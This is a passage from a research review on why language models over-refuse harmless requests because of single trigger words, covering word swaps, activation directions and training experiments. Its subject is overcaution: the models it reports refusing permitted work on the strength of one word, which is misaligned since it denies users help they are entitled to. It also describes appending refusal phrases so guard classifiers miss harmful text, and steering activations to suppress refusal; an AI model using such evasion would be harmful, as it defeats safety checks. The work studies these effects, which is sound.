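| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | +34 | +21 | +46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | +10 | +8 | +29 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | +9 | +7 | +18 |
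| Phi-4-mini | 4% | +7 | +4 | +11 |

All but two of these increases are statistically significant, and both exceptions are from the smallest model. The word had the least effect in the middle of the prompt. Sensitivity did not decrease with model size in the Qwen family, where the largest model reacted most strongly to a word at the end of the prompt.

Differences in percentage points partly reflect each model's starting rate. Llama's rate rose from 3 to 32 percent, an increase of about 2.7 in log-odds, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 22 to 71 percent, an increase of about 2.2. Llama reacted more strongly on that scale, although log-odds calculated from averages over many prompts are only a rough guide.

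These prompts are harmful, so the extra refusals are not errors. The test shows that an unrelated word can change the decision, but it provides little evidence about over-refusal. To test over-refusal, Zhang and colleagues added one of ten words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 ordinary requests that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1 percent of the time. Refusal rose to between 26 and 58 percent, depending on the word. With neutral words of similar length, it stayed at 2 percent or below, except for one word that reached 9 percent. The average difference was 37 percentage points.

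The ten words come from the extreme end of a ranking of more than 71,000, so a typical word would have far less effect. The model also treated the added word as part of the request in nearly every refusal.

### Replacing one word

Replacing a word that already belongs to the request avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models refused, all from OR-Bench's Hard-1K subset. They used a measurement inside the model, explained below, to find the word that contributed most to refusal, and replaced it with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an inert word in the same prompts changed the rate by at most 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

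In a second run, the researchers made separate edits for each model, choosing the word from a ranking of the whole vocabulary. They also applied the edits to harmless XSTest questions.

| Model | Refusal, unedited Hard-1K | Drop, sensitive word replaced | Drop, inert word replaced | Drop on XSTest, sensitive word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 points | 3.6 points | 6.0 points |
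| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 24.6 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | 27.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 23.2 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | 28.7 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | 26.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 20.4 | 3.3 | 11.2 |

One word accounts for between 25 and 44 percent of the original refusals in all eight models. Llama seems much less sensitive than the others when the drop is measured in percentage points, because it refused only 12.7 percent of these prompts to begin with.

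Some of the drop comes from edits that changed the request. The model that proposed the synonyms had also judged that they kept the original meaning, so the researchers used a different model, GPT-6 Luna, to check whether each edited prompt still made the same request. It accepted 61 percent of the sensitive-word replacements in the first run and 33 percent in the second, compared with 86 and 81 percent of the inert-word replacements. A third model, Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted more of the sensitive-word replacements, at 79 and 53 percent.

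Among the pairs that GPT-6 Luna accepted, replacing the sensitive word still lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points in the first run and by 5 to 19 in the second. The inert replacements lowered it by 1 to 4 points. For the effect of wording alone, 2 to 16 points is a better estimate than the original 3 to 28 points. It could be somewhat too low, because the words that matter most may also be the hardest to replace exactly. In that case, the check would discard the strongest cases. No human annotators have compared the pairs.

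Correct refusals also depend on single words. Comparable replacements in harmful prompts lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 11 points among the pairs that GPT-6 Luna accepted. The share of replies that a separate classifier judged harmful rose by at most 4 points. Part of the gap is probably due to how refusals are defined, since a reply that deflects the request without explicitly refusing doesn't count as a refusal, even though it provides nothing harmful.

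### Measuring a word's effect inside the model

Refusal rates show that a word matters, but ten replies give only a coarse estimate of how much. Zhang and colleagues looked for a finer measure in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Each token has a long list of these numbers, called a vector, which the model updates in every layer. After the user's prompt, the software adds a few tokens that mark where the assistant's answer starts. At the last of these, the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet generated any of its answer. The researchers recorded the vectors for the last two of these added tokens in one late layer.

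They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair consisted of a harm word and a neutral word of the same length, such as "illegal" and "compass". They added both words in turn to the end of every prompt and subtracted one vector from the other:

D(p, w) = h(p, harm word) − h(p, neutral word)

Here p is the prompt, w is the word pair and h is the recorded vector. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of having any stray word at the end. The result is 2,304 difference vectors, which the researchers split into four parts:

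D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

The first part, μ, is the average over all prompts and words. A is what a particular prompt adds to that average, B is what a particular word adds, and I is the remainder. For a simple example with single numbers, suppose that two harm words shift one prompt by 5 and 3, and another prompt by 3 and 1. The average shift is 3. The first prompt and the first word each add 1, the second prompt and the second word each subtract 1, and I is zero in all four cases.

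In Qwen3.5-4B, the average difference μ, which is the effect common to all harm words, accounted for 30 percent of the total squared length of the differences at one of the two tokens. That was twice the 15 percent due to differences between individual words. Differences between prompts accounted for 32 percent and the remainder for 23 percent. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift pointed in a similar direction to μ, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This common direction serves as the measure of a word's effect.

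To check whether the direction generalized beyond the 96 prompts and 24 words used to fit it, the researchers divided both into four groups and tested each group with a direction computed from the others. The harm word moved the model along the direction in 95 percent of these new combinations. The size of the movement also predicted the rise in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after subtracting the average effect of each prompt and each word. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of the other seven models, and the correlations for new insertions ranged from 0.32 to 0.77. In every model, the direction predicted refusal better than at least 997 of 1,000 random directions.

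### Does the direction cause refusals?

Harm words could move the model along this direction but cause refusals through a different mechanism, which would still produce a correlation. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues changed the activations directly and kept the text the same. They added or subtracted the average shift, μ, at the last two tokens before the answer.

Adding 1.5 doses to unedited prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, depending on the model. Subtracting 1.5 doses from prompts with an inserted harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. Half the dose moved refusal the same way, but less. Random changes of equal size moved refusal by at most 2 points. The researchers also enlarged the random changes until they disturbed the model's next-word predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. The enlarged changes still affected refusal less than the real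 direction in every model.

A second test removed the common effect exactly. The researchers subtracted a doses from the version with the harm word and added a doses to the version with the neutral word, which left this difference between them:

D_new = (1 − 2a) · μ + R

R is everything specific to the prompt and the word. When a = 0.5, the first term disappears and R stays the same. Refusal fell by 8.0 points in the version with the harm word and rose by 8.6 points in the other. The number of replies that carried out the request moved by similar amounts in the opposite direction, so the replies also changed in substance.

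The direction is therefore a cause of refusal, but it does not account for all of it. Subtracting 1.5 doses reversed 92 percent of an inserted word's effect in two of the models but only 41 percent in Llama. On Hard-1K, subtracting three doses lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate only from 88.6 percent to about 67 percent.

### Ranking 71,583 words

With this direction, the researchers could score any word without collecting replies. They added each of 71,583 English words to the end of 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused, measured the movement along the direction, and averaged it over the prompts. They expressed the scores in standard deviations, calculated across all Hard-1K prompts.

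Most words had very little effect. The middle 80 percent scored between −0.43 and +0.15, and 70 percent of all words scored below zero. The highest score was +1.05. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked at the top, while "bomb" was at the 97th percentile and "shoot" at the 91st.

The ranking predicted the model's behavior on prompts and words that the researchers had not used to build the ranking. They added 40 words from across the ranking to 64 other prompts that the model refused about half the time. Words from the bottom 1 percent lowered refusal by 16.5 points on average, and words from the top 1 percent raised it by 36.7. The mere presence of a stray word cannot explain the result, since some words lower refusal.

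People predict these effects poorly. Before they had the ranking, the researchers picked six groups of words, 24 in total, that they expected to reassure the model, including educational, professional and fictional terms. No group reliably lowered refusal, and words about containment raised it by 7.5 points.

Rankings for different models agree only moderately, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.81. But 60 words are in the top 1 percent for all eight models, whereas unrelated rankings would almost certainly have none in common there.

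A word's score also depends on the prompts used to measure it, so a list of trigger words is valid only for the kind of prompt that produced it. When the researchers repeated the ranking with 40 ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, the correlation with the first ranking was only 0.32. "Bomb" dropped to the 70th percentile and "shoot" to the 25th, while "hack" dropped from the 99th to the 49th. Weapon words may have more effect on a request that already looks suspicious than on one that doesn't.

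The scores are even less informative about a particular prompt. The difference in score between a word and its synonym did not predict how much the replacement would lower refusal in a given prompt. How far the replacement moved that prompt along the direction did predict it, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.80. Most of the drop in refusal came from removing the original word, since choosing the synonym with the lowest score lowered refusal by only 2 to 8 points more than choosing a random synonym without harmful associations.

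### Late layers and attention

A language model has two main ways of updating a token's vector. Attention and similar mixing layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward layers transform what is already there. A natural explanation for trigger words is that the model pays too much attention to them. Shi and colleagues proposed this in 2024, based on a score they call information flow:

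I = | Σ_h A_h · ∂L/∂A_h |

A_h is the attention that head h, one part of the model, gives to a word, and L is the model's prediction loss. The derivative measures how much the loss changes with that attention, so a word scores high if the model attends to it and that attention affects the prediction.

Shi and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B to classify XSTest questions as safe or unsafe. They compared the score of the same word in harmless and harmful questions, such as "kill" in a question about a Python process and in one about a person. The scores were similar, so the researchers concluded that the models had a shortcut towards harmful words.

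By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, just before answering, gave a harm word about as much attention as the neutral word that replaced it (7.17 and 7.36, summed over all attention heads). The feed-forward layers contributed 73 percent of the movement along the direction, and direct attention to the word contributed 1 percent. Nearly all of the movement appeared from layer 18 of 32 onwards. At the word's own token, the difference between a harm word and its neutral counterpart was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. The model processes the word early, and later layers convert the result into movement towards refusal.

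Attention could still matter despite these figures, because the feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt have no direct access to the word and depend on other layers to bring the information there. Equal attention to "illegal" and "compass" can also bring in very different content. The information available to attention heads at the word's token was enough to distinguish new harm words from neutral ones with 92 to 98 percent accuracy. Most of Qwen3.5-4B's mixing layers use a mechanism other than standard attention, so older models may work differently.

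The two studies also answer different questions. Shi and colleagues put the same word in two contexts and asked for a safety label each time. Zhang and colleagues compared two words in a single context and measured the model's state before an ordinary answer.

The similar scores in the first study are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model needs the word "kill" to interpret either question correctly and should rely on it in both. The formula also takes an absolute value, which hides whether the word pushed the prediction towards "safe" or "unsafe". Zhang and colleagues' direction distinguishes harmful from harmless questions on XSTest, even though "kill" is often the most influential word in both. A random harmful question scored higher along the direction than a random harmless one in at least 94 percent of comparisons, so the models used the rest of the sentence as well as reacting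 to the word.

### Why attribution does not prove cause

Information flow is one of several attribution methods, which estimate how much each word of the input contributed to a model's output. Yuan and colleagues tested three others on refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the results with the words that XSB labels as likely to cause a refusal. SHAP, which averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, matched the labels with 82 percent accuracy. Integrated gradients reached 76 percent. Feature ablation, which masks one word at a time and measures the change in output, reached 71 percent.

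These percentages measure agreement with human expectations. Nobody established that the labelled words caused these particular refusals, so a method that correctly found an unexpected trigger would get a lower accuracy score.

Different methods can also give different answers about the same model because they measure different things. Suppose a model's chance of refusing is 60 percent when "kill" is visible and "process" is masked, 10 percent when both are visible, and zero in all other cases. Masking "kill" in the full prompt lowers refusal by 10 points, so feature ablation gives the word a score of 10. SHAP averages this with the 60 points that "kill" adds when "process" is masked, which gives 35. Both calculations are correct, but only the first measures the effect of removing the word from the actual prompt.

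OVERBENCH's attribution results are even less direct, because they come from small classifiers that can predict a refusal from a word that merely tends to accompany the real cause. Pu and colleagues found that tokens related to theft or insults ranked highly across several model families, and that Llama models reacted to a more varied set of tokens than Qwen or Gemma models.

A stronger test is to change the word and run the original model again. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) does this with a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour. Attribution pointed to these two words in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model answered once neutral words replaced them. The paper infers shortcut learning, but one example without an inert control cannot rule out chance or a general effect of editing the prompt. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) also combines attribution with word replacement, but on only five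 XSTest prompts. Zhang and colleagues' swaps are more convincing because they cover hundreds of prompts, repeat each one and include inert replacements.

### One refusal direction or several?

Zhang and colleagues' direction belongs to a longer line of research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Erasing it made them stop refusing most harmful requests.

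This contrast includes every difference between the two sets of instructions, such as the user's purpose, the topic and the vocabulary, so it cannot show how much a single word contributes. Because Zhang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the added word, their direction may differ from the one Arditi and colleagues found.

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found whole cones of them. A cone consists of all the combinations

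r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the b's are vectors at right angles to each other. Every direction in the cone raises refusal when added and lowers it when removed.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also required that removing one direction leave the model's use of the other intact. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test, which suggests that models have more than one mechanism for refusing.

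Refusals of different kinds also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 types of refusal, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and over-refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the 11 increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that separate directions for missing knowledge and for safety change the reason a model gives for refusing.

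Different directions can have the same effect in a simple model where refusal depends only on the component of the activations along one vector w. Adding α times a direction r changes that component by α(w · r), so any r that points even partly towards w will cause refusals if α is large enough. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to w needs twice the strength that w itself would. Joad and colleagues chose strengths that made the models refuse at least 90 percent of harmful prompts, which would hide such differences. This simple model doesn't account for the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, but it shows why successfully steering a model along a direction does not prove that the model normally uses it. Zhang and colleagues have additional evidence, because they found that real words move the model along their direction and that larger movements go with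 more refusals.

Over-refusal and correct refusal may not share a single direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks that involved sensitive text, such as translating a dangerous question. They computed an over-refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for the requests it answered from those for the requests it refused. This direction varied from task to task, and its cosine similarity with the direction for harmful requests was only 0.41. Removing the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than over-refusals. A word could thus cause an over-refusal partly through changes that a single direction does not measure. This is consistent with the large share of Hard-1K refusals that remained even after three doses.

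### Judging a request harmless and refusing it anyway

The studies so far leave open whether a refusal direction represents harm or only the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that Llama and Qwen models represent the two separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the answer, and examined the models' mistakes at each position.

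At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmless requests that the model refused resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Just before the response, they resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. The activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for refused harmful requests at the first position and those for answered harmless requests at the second. The activations thus seemed to reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second.

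The researchers acknowledge that this pattern could also arise if the model's assessment of a request's harmfulness changed between the two positions, so that the second also reflected harm. To test which explanation was right, they computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. They then put a harmless request, such as making a cake, into a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

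Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction had represented harm, it should have changed the answer too. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. However, "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a direction that merely promotes refusing words would make "No" more likely whatever the model had concluded about harm. This supports the view that the direction affects the form of the answer, but it makes the unchanged "No" less informative about the model's judgment.

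If the two representations are separate, a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. A trigger word could then cause over-refusal either by making the request look harmful to the model or by pushing the model towards refusal while the request still looks harmless. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these two causes, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that they call for opposite remedies, namely better safety data for the first and a repair to how the model uses its representation for the second.

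Zhao and colleagues' results make the second route plausible for some over-refusals, but they do not show how often single words cause refusals this way. The study found that refused harmless requests resemble answered ones on average, but individual requests may differ. Activations that separate harmful from harmless requests may also reflect topic or vocabulary. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, which is compatible with this possibility.

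Maskey and colleagues found over-refused requests among the answered requests for the same task even at the final token, whereas Zhao and colleagues found them closer to refused requests there. The two studies used different prompts and comparisons. In Maskey and colleagues' data, the wording of each task strongly shaped the activations, which could have hidden a smaller difference between refused and answered requests.

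Zhang and colleagues' experiments also leave open whether a word changes how harmful the model judges a request to be or affects refusal directly. They took their direction from the tokens just before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. But the harm words Zhang's group added became part of the request as the model understood it, so the direction could also carry a change in judged harm. The synonym swaps could better separate these effects. Researchers could measure harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal just before the answer, both before and after a checked swap. If only the refusal measurement changed, the word would be affecting the decision without changing the model's judgment of harm.

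### From selected prompts to ordinary use

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Many of the prompts used to test added words were ones the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, while those used to test synonym swaps were mostly ones the models refused. A word changes the refusal rate most on prompts that get mixed responses, so these prompts are useful for detecting whether the word has an effect but not for estimating how often it affects ordinary users.

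The same kind of swap that lowered refusal by 5 to 29 points on Hard-1K lowered it by 1 to 13 points on harmless XSTest questions. Researchers wrote the XSTest questions to look dangerous, so the average effect on everyday requests is probably even smaller.

Within the Qwen family, adding a word had a larger effect on larger models, which gives no reason to assume that models with more than 27 billion parameters are immune. But one family is not enough to establish a trend, and commercial systems also have different safety training. Researchers could repeat the tests of added and replaced words on closed models, since those tests need only the replies, but the internal measurements require access to the activations.

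All prompts and words were in English. A word's closest translation may have different associations, and a language that joins several words into one would need a different method for one-word edits.

The Qwen models also answered without written reasoning, because the researchers had disabled it. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model depended on both its written reasoning and a direction in its activations. Such reasoning might establish that a word is harmless in context, or it might focus on the word and make refusal more likely.

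## Training experiments that create trigger words

The one-word experiments used models that were already trained, so they cannot show where a trigger word's effect comes from. The keyword experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* tests this most directly because it changed the training data.

### Attaching a refusal to one word

The researchers fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Base models have not yet been trained as assistants, which limits interference from earlier safety training. Each training set combined the 256 harmful queries with 1,024 ordinary instructions and their answers. The answers to the harmful queries explained what was wrong with the request. In each of the five variants described earlier, a stock refusal came before the explanation only if the query contained one chosen word.

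The researchers then asked each model 50 harmless questions per word. A reply counted as compliance only if it did what the user asked, so partial refusals and evasive warnings did not count. The table shows compliance for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column averages the four variants in which the stock refusal was paired with a different word.

| Word in the harmless question | No stock refusals | Refusals attached to another word | Refusals attached to this word |
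|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Compliance with "shoot" questions fell from 88 to 72 percent when the refusals were paired with "shoot", and hardly changed when they were paired with any other word. Compliance with "money" questions fell from 60 to 36 percent when the refusals were paired with "money", but it also fell to 42 percent in all four of the other variants. So only 6 points of the drop, or three questions out of 50, are specific to "money".

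Averaging over the five words reduces noise and separates the general effect of adding refusals from the effect of attaching them to a particular word.

| Model | No stock refusals | Refusals attached to another word | Refusals attached to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0% | 70.9% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8% | 58.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% | 52.5% | 44.4% |

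The effect specific to the word is the difference between the last two columns, 8 to 15 points. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and word, compliance was lowest in the variant that attached refusals to that word, and in the other two it tied for lowest. If the placement of the refusals made no difference, we would expect this in about four of the 20.

The variants differed only in where the stock refusals went, so the result is causal evidence that pairing a word with a stock refusal increased sensitivity to that word. Harmful queries alone don't explain the increase, because all five words appeared in them in every variant, including the one without stock refusals.

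The general decline in the third column probably occurs because training on one prompt affects the responses to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this spillover with K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the model treats two prompts, x′ and x. The higher K is, the more a training step on x changes the response to x′. Throughout the safety training of Qwen2.5 1.5B, K stayed high between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. During the early and middle phases, the chance of refusing even a normal prompt reached about 10 percent.

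Similarity does not obviously explain why the rate for "money" questions fell so much more than the rates for the other words in Llama. The rate for "steal" questions started almost as low, at 64 percent, and did not fall in the other variants. In Mistral, the rate for "money" questions stayed at 52 percent in two of the other variants and fell to about 40 percent in the remaining two. With only 50 questions per word, some of this unevenness may be due to chance.

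The training sets may also exaggerate what happens in a commercial model. The 1,024 ordinary instructions were sampled at random from a general collection, so they probably included few harmless questions about shooting or stealing. Such questions would have weakened the link between words like these and refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this, since 248 harmless examples built around cues from the harmful training data led to much less over-refusal than about 22,000 general ones.

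### Fixed openings and varied refusals

Unlike an explanation, a stock refusal declines the request and begins many answers with nearly the same words. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained one version to begin every answer to a harmful query with "Thank you for asking!", followed by the usual explanation. For another version, they replaced the stock refusals with 15 differently worded ones. The table shows compliance with the harmless questions in XSTest and OKTest combined.

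| Start of the answers to harmful queries | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 65% | 76% | 68% | 71% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 45% | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One of 15 varied refusals | 55% | 63% | 48% | 55% |
| Stock refusal | 40% | 52% | 48% | 47% |

In Mistral, the polite greeting reduced compliance as much as the stock refusal did. In Llama, the greeting reduced it by 20 points, compared with 25 for the stock refusal, but in Qwen by only 6, compared with 24. Repetition can therefore cause much of the drop in compliance even without refusal language, though how much depends on the model.

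The likely reason is that the greeting only ever preceded an explanation of why a request was a problem. A model that has learned to use the greeting whenever a query resembles a harmful one then tends to continue with a warning. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, a model trained with the greeting thanked the user, warned that plumbing can be dangerous and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on explanations alone suggested epoxy putty.

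Varying the refusals recovered 8 to 15 points of compliance in three of the models and none in Gemma. Compliance stayed below the level reached with explanations alone, so repetition does not account for the refusals' whole effect. With varied refusals, Mistral also complied with 9 to 10 percent of the prompts in two harmful test sets, up from at most 1 percent with stock refusals.

Moving the refusal from the start of the training answer to the end raised Llama's compliance with harmless questions from 40 to 56 percent. The other three models improved by 7 to 16 points. This fits gradient starvation, since a model can predict a stock opening from a surface cue alone.

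Larger models also over-refused more after training with stock refusals. Compliance was 19 points lower in Llama 3.1 70B and 27 points lower in Qwen2.5 72B than after training with explanations alone. The keyword variants covered only the four smaller models, so whether a single word would become a trigger as easily in a larger model is untested.

### What the trained models react to

The researchers also examined the first token of each reply. They measured the model's uncertainty about it as entropy:

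H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is zero if one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. On harmful prompts, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training with stock refusals and 1.11 after training on explanations alone. On XSTest's harmless questions, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84, respectively. The model trained with stock refusals usually put most of its probability on one first token, even when the question was harmless.

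To see which parts of a question influenced the opening, the researchers blanked out one token at a time and recorded how the entropy changed. They then sorted the results for 153 harmless questions by hand.

| Most influential part of the question | Trained with stock refusals | Trained on explanations alone |
|---|---|---|
| A risky word | 88 | 1 |
| A meaningless token | 48 | 2 |
| Words that carry the meaning | 17 | 150 |

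The contrast between the two models is large, but a change in entropy does not mean quite the same thing in each. After training with stock refusals, the first token largely determines whether the reply is a refusal, so a change in entropy is closely tied to that decision. Without stock refusals, the first token is a weaker sign of whether the model will help. The counts are consistent with a shortcut based on risky words, but the keyword experiment is better evidence because it changed the suspected cause.

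### Refusal phrases that make harmful responses look safe

Safety classifiers can also learn the opposite association, where a phrase makes them less likely to flag a text. *When Refusal Looks Safe* traces one such effect to the labels in two training sets for guard models that judge responses. The table shows how these sets label responses to harmful prompts.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
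|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

The labels may be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless, but the data lack responses that decline and then provide harmful content anyway. This gap arises because developers often get their unharmful responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and their harmful ones from models without it, which tend to comply.

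Refusals are strongly associated with unharmful responses. In GR-Train, the odds that a response is harmful are 20,491 to 2,833 without a refusal and 114 to 19,636 with one. That is a difference of 7.1 in log-odds, whereas a verdict made with 90 percent confidence is 2.2 from the threshold. In WildGuardMix, every refusal of a harmful prompt is unharmful.

The researchers then added refusal phrases to harmful responses without changing the rest of the text. They tested nine guard models on 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest. They counted a response as newly missed if the guard originally labeled it harmful but labeled it unharmful with at least one of three refusal phrases added. They also tested three control phrases that weren't refusals, including a statement about geography, to measure the effect of adding any sentence.

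| Guard model | Caught originally | Newly missed, refusal phrases | Newly missed, control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
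| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All percentages are shares of the full set of harmful responses. WildGuard already missed about a third of them, and the refusal phrases made it miss another 37.7 percent. It caught only about 30 percent no matter which phrase the researchers added. The rule that one flip in three is enough barely affects WildGuard's rate, because a single phrase produced the entire 37.7 percent. The rule affects GuardReasoner 1B's rate more, since its most effective phrase alone reached 17.4 percent.

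The phrases cause the changes in verdict. The harmful content stayed the same, and control sentences in the same position changed far fewer of WildGuard's verdicts. The link to the training data is a correlation across models. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix and the two GuardReasoner models on GR-Train. Apart from Llama Guard 3 1B, these three show the largest gap between the effect of the phrases and that of the controls. The two Nemotron models, trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it, show almost no gap. The training data of the other four guards are not public.

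These guards differ in more than their training data. Within the Llama Guard 3 family, the excess over the controls is 13.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, a gap as large as some of the gaps between groups. Size cannot explain the contrast between WildGuard (7 billion parameters) and the larger Nemotron model (8 billion), but differences in the underlying models or training methods could. The study did not include retraining a guard on corrected labels. Adding harmful responses that contain refusals to WildGuardMix and retraining WildGuard would be a much stronger test.

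It is also unclear why Aegis2 would help. The dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger, offer an alternative or change the subject. These do not supply the missing examples of harmful responses with refusals, but they make the absence of a refusal a weaker sign of harm. In WildGuardMix, 78 percent of the responses without a refusal are harmful. Adding 5,200 safe responses without refusals would lower that share to 53 percent. A classifier that only looked for a refusal would then label about 72 percent of the examples correctly, down from 89 percent, so it would gain more accuracy from learning to recognize harmful content.

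### Why a complete refusal works better than a fragment

The researchers split two of the phrases into parts and tested each part on WildGuard.

| Words added to the harmful response | Newly missed |
|---|---|
| The end of a refusal, which declines nothing by itself | 0% |
| The first words of a refusal | 4.6% |
| A longer part of the refusal | 10.0% |
| The complete refusal | 21.4% |
| An apology | 7.1% |
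| An apology and the first words of a refusal | 16.0% |
| An apology and the complete refusal | 37.7% |

A fragment of a refusal is much more ambiguous than a complete one. An apology can also begin a helpful answer, as in GPT-4's reply about the dead hamster, and "cannot" appears in many sentences that aren't refusals. Complete refusals appear in the training data almost exclusively in responses labeled "unharmful", so a classifier that has learned this association should react more strongly as the phrase becomes more clearly a refusal.

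"Token" is therefore a poor name for this cue. Adding one more word can change the verdict on some responses, but no single word explains the effect, and the final words of the refusal have no effect without the beginning. WildGuard seems to detect that the phrase is a refusal, then give it too much weight when the rest of the response is plainly harmful. A search for individual trigger words would miss this kind of shortcut.

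Completeness does not fully explain the effect either. Across six complete refusals, the share of newly missed responses ranged from 7.1 to 37.7 percent. The least effective refusal had no more effect on WildGuard than an apology alone, but it was the most effective of the six on GuardReasoner 1B, at 18.9 percent. The researchers took their three main phrases from the most common refusals in WildGuardMix, so WildGuard may respond partly to familiar wording. Familiarity could also explain why, in Pinneri and Louizos's paraphrase experiment, Llama Guard 3 8B sometimes gave an unusual refusal a much lower safety score than a standard one.

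Five of the guards also give a separate label for whether a response is a refusal. When a phrase changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful, the refusal label also changed in 62 percent of cases, compared with only 19 percent for Qwen3Guard 8B. A phrase can therefore cause a guard to classify a response as unharmful without classifying it as a refusal. The researchers later reduced the effect by disabling a small set of internal components, which left recognition of genuine refusals largely intact.

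### Models trained to resist injected instructions

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model is supposed to process, such as a web page. Developers train chat models and separate filters to recognise or ignore these instructions. Many example attacks contain words like "ignore" or "override", which also appear in ordinary technical writing.

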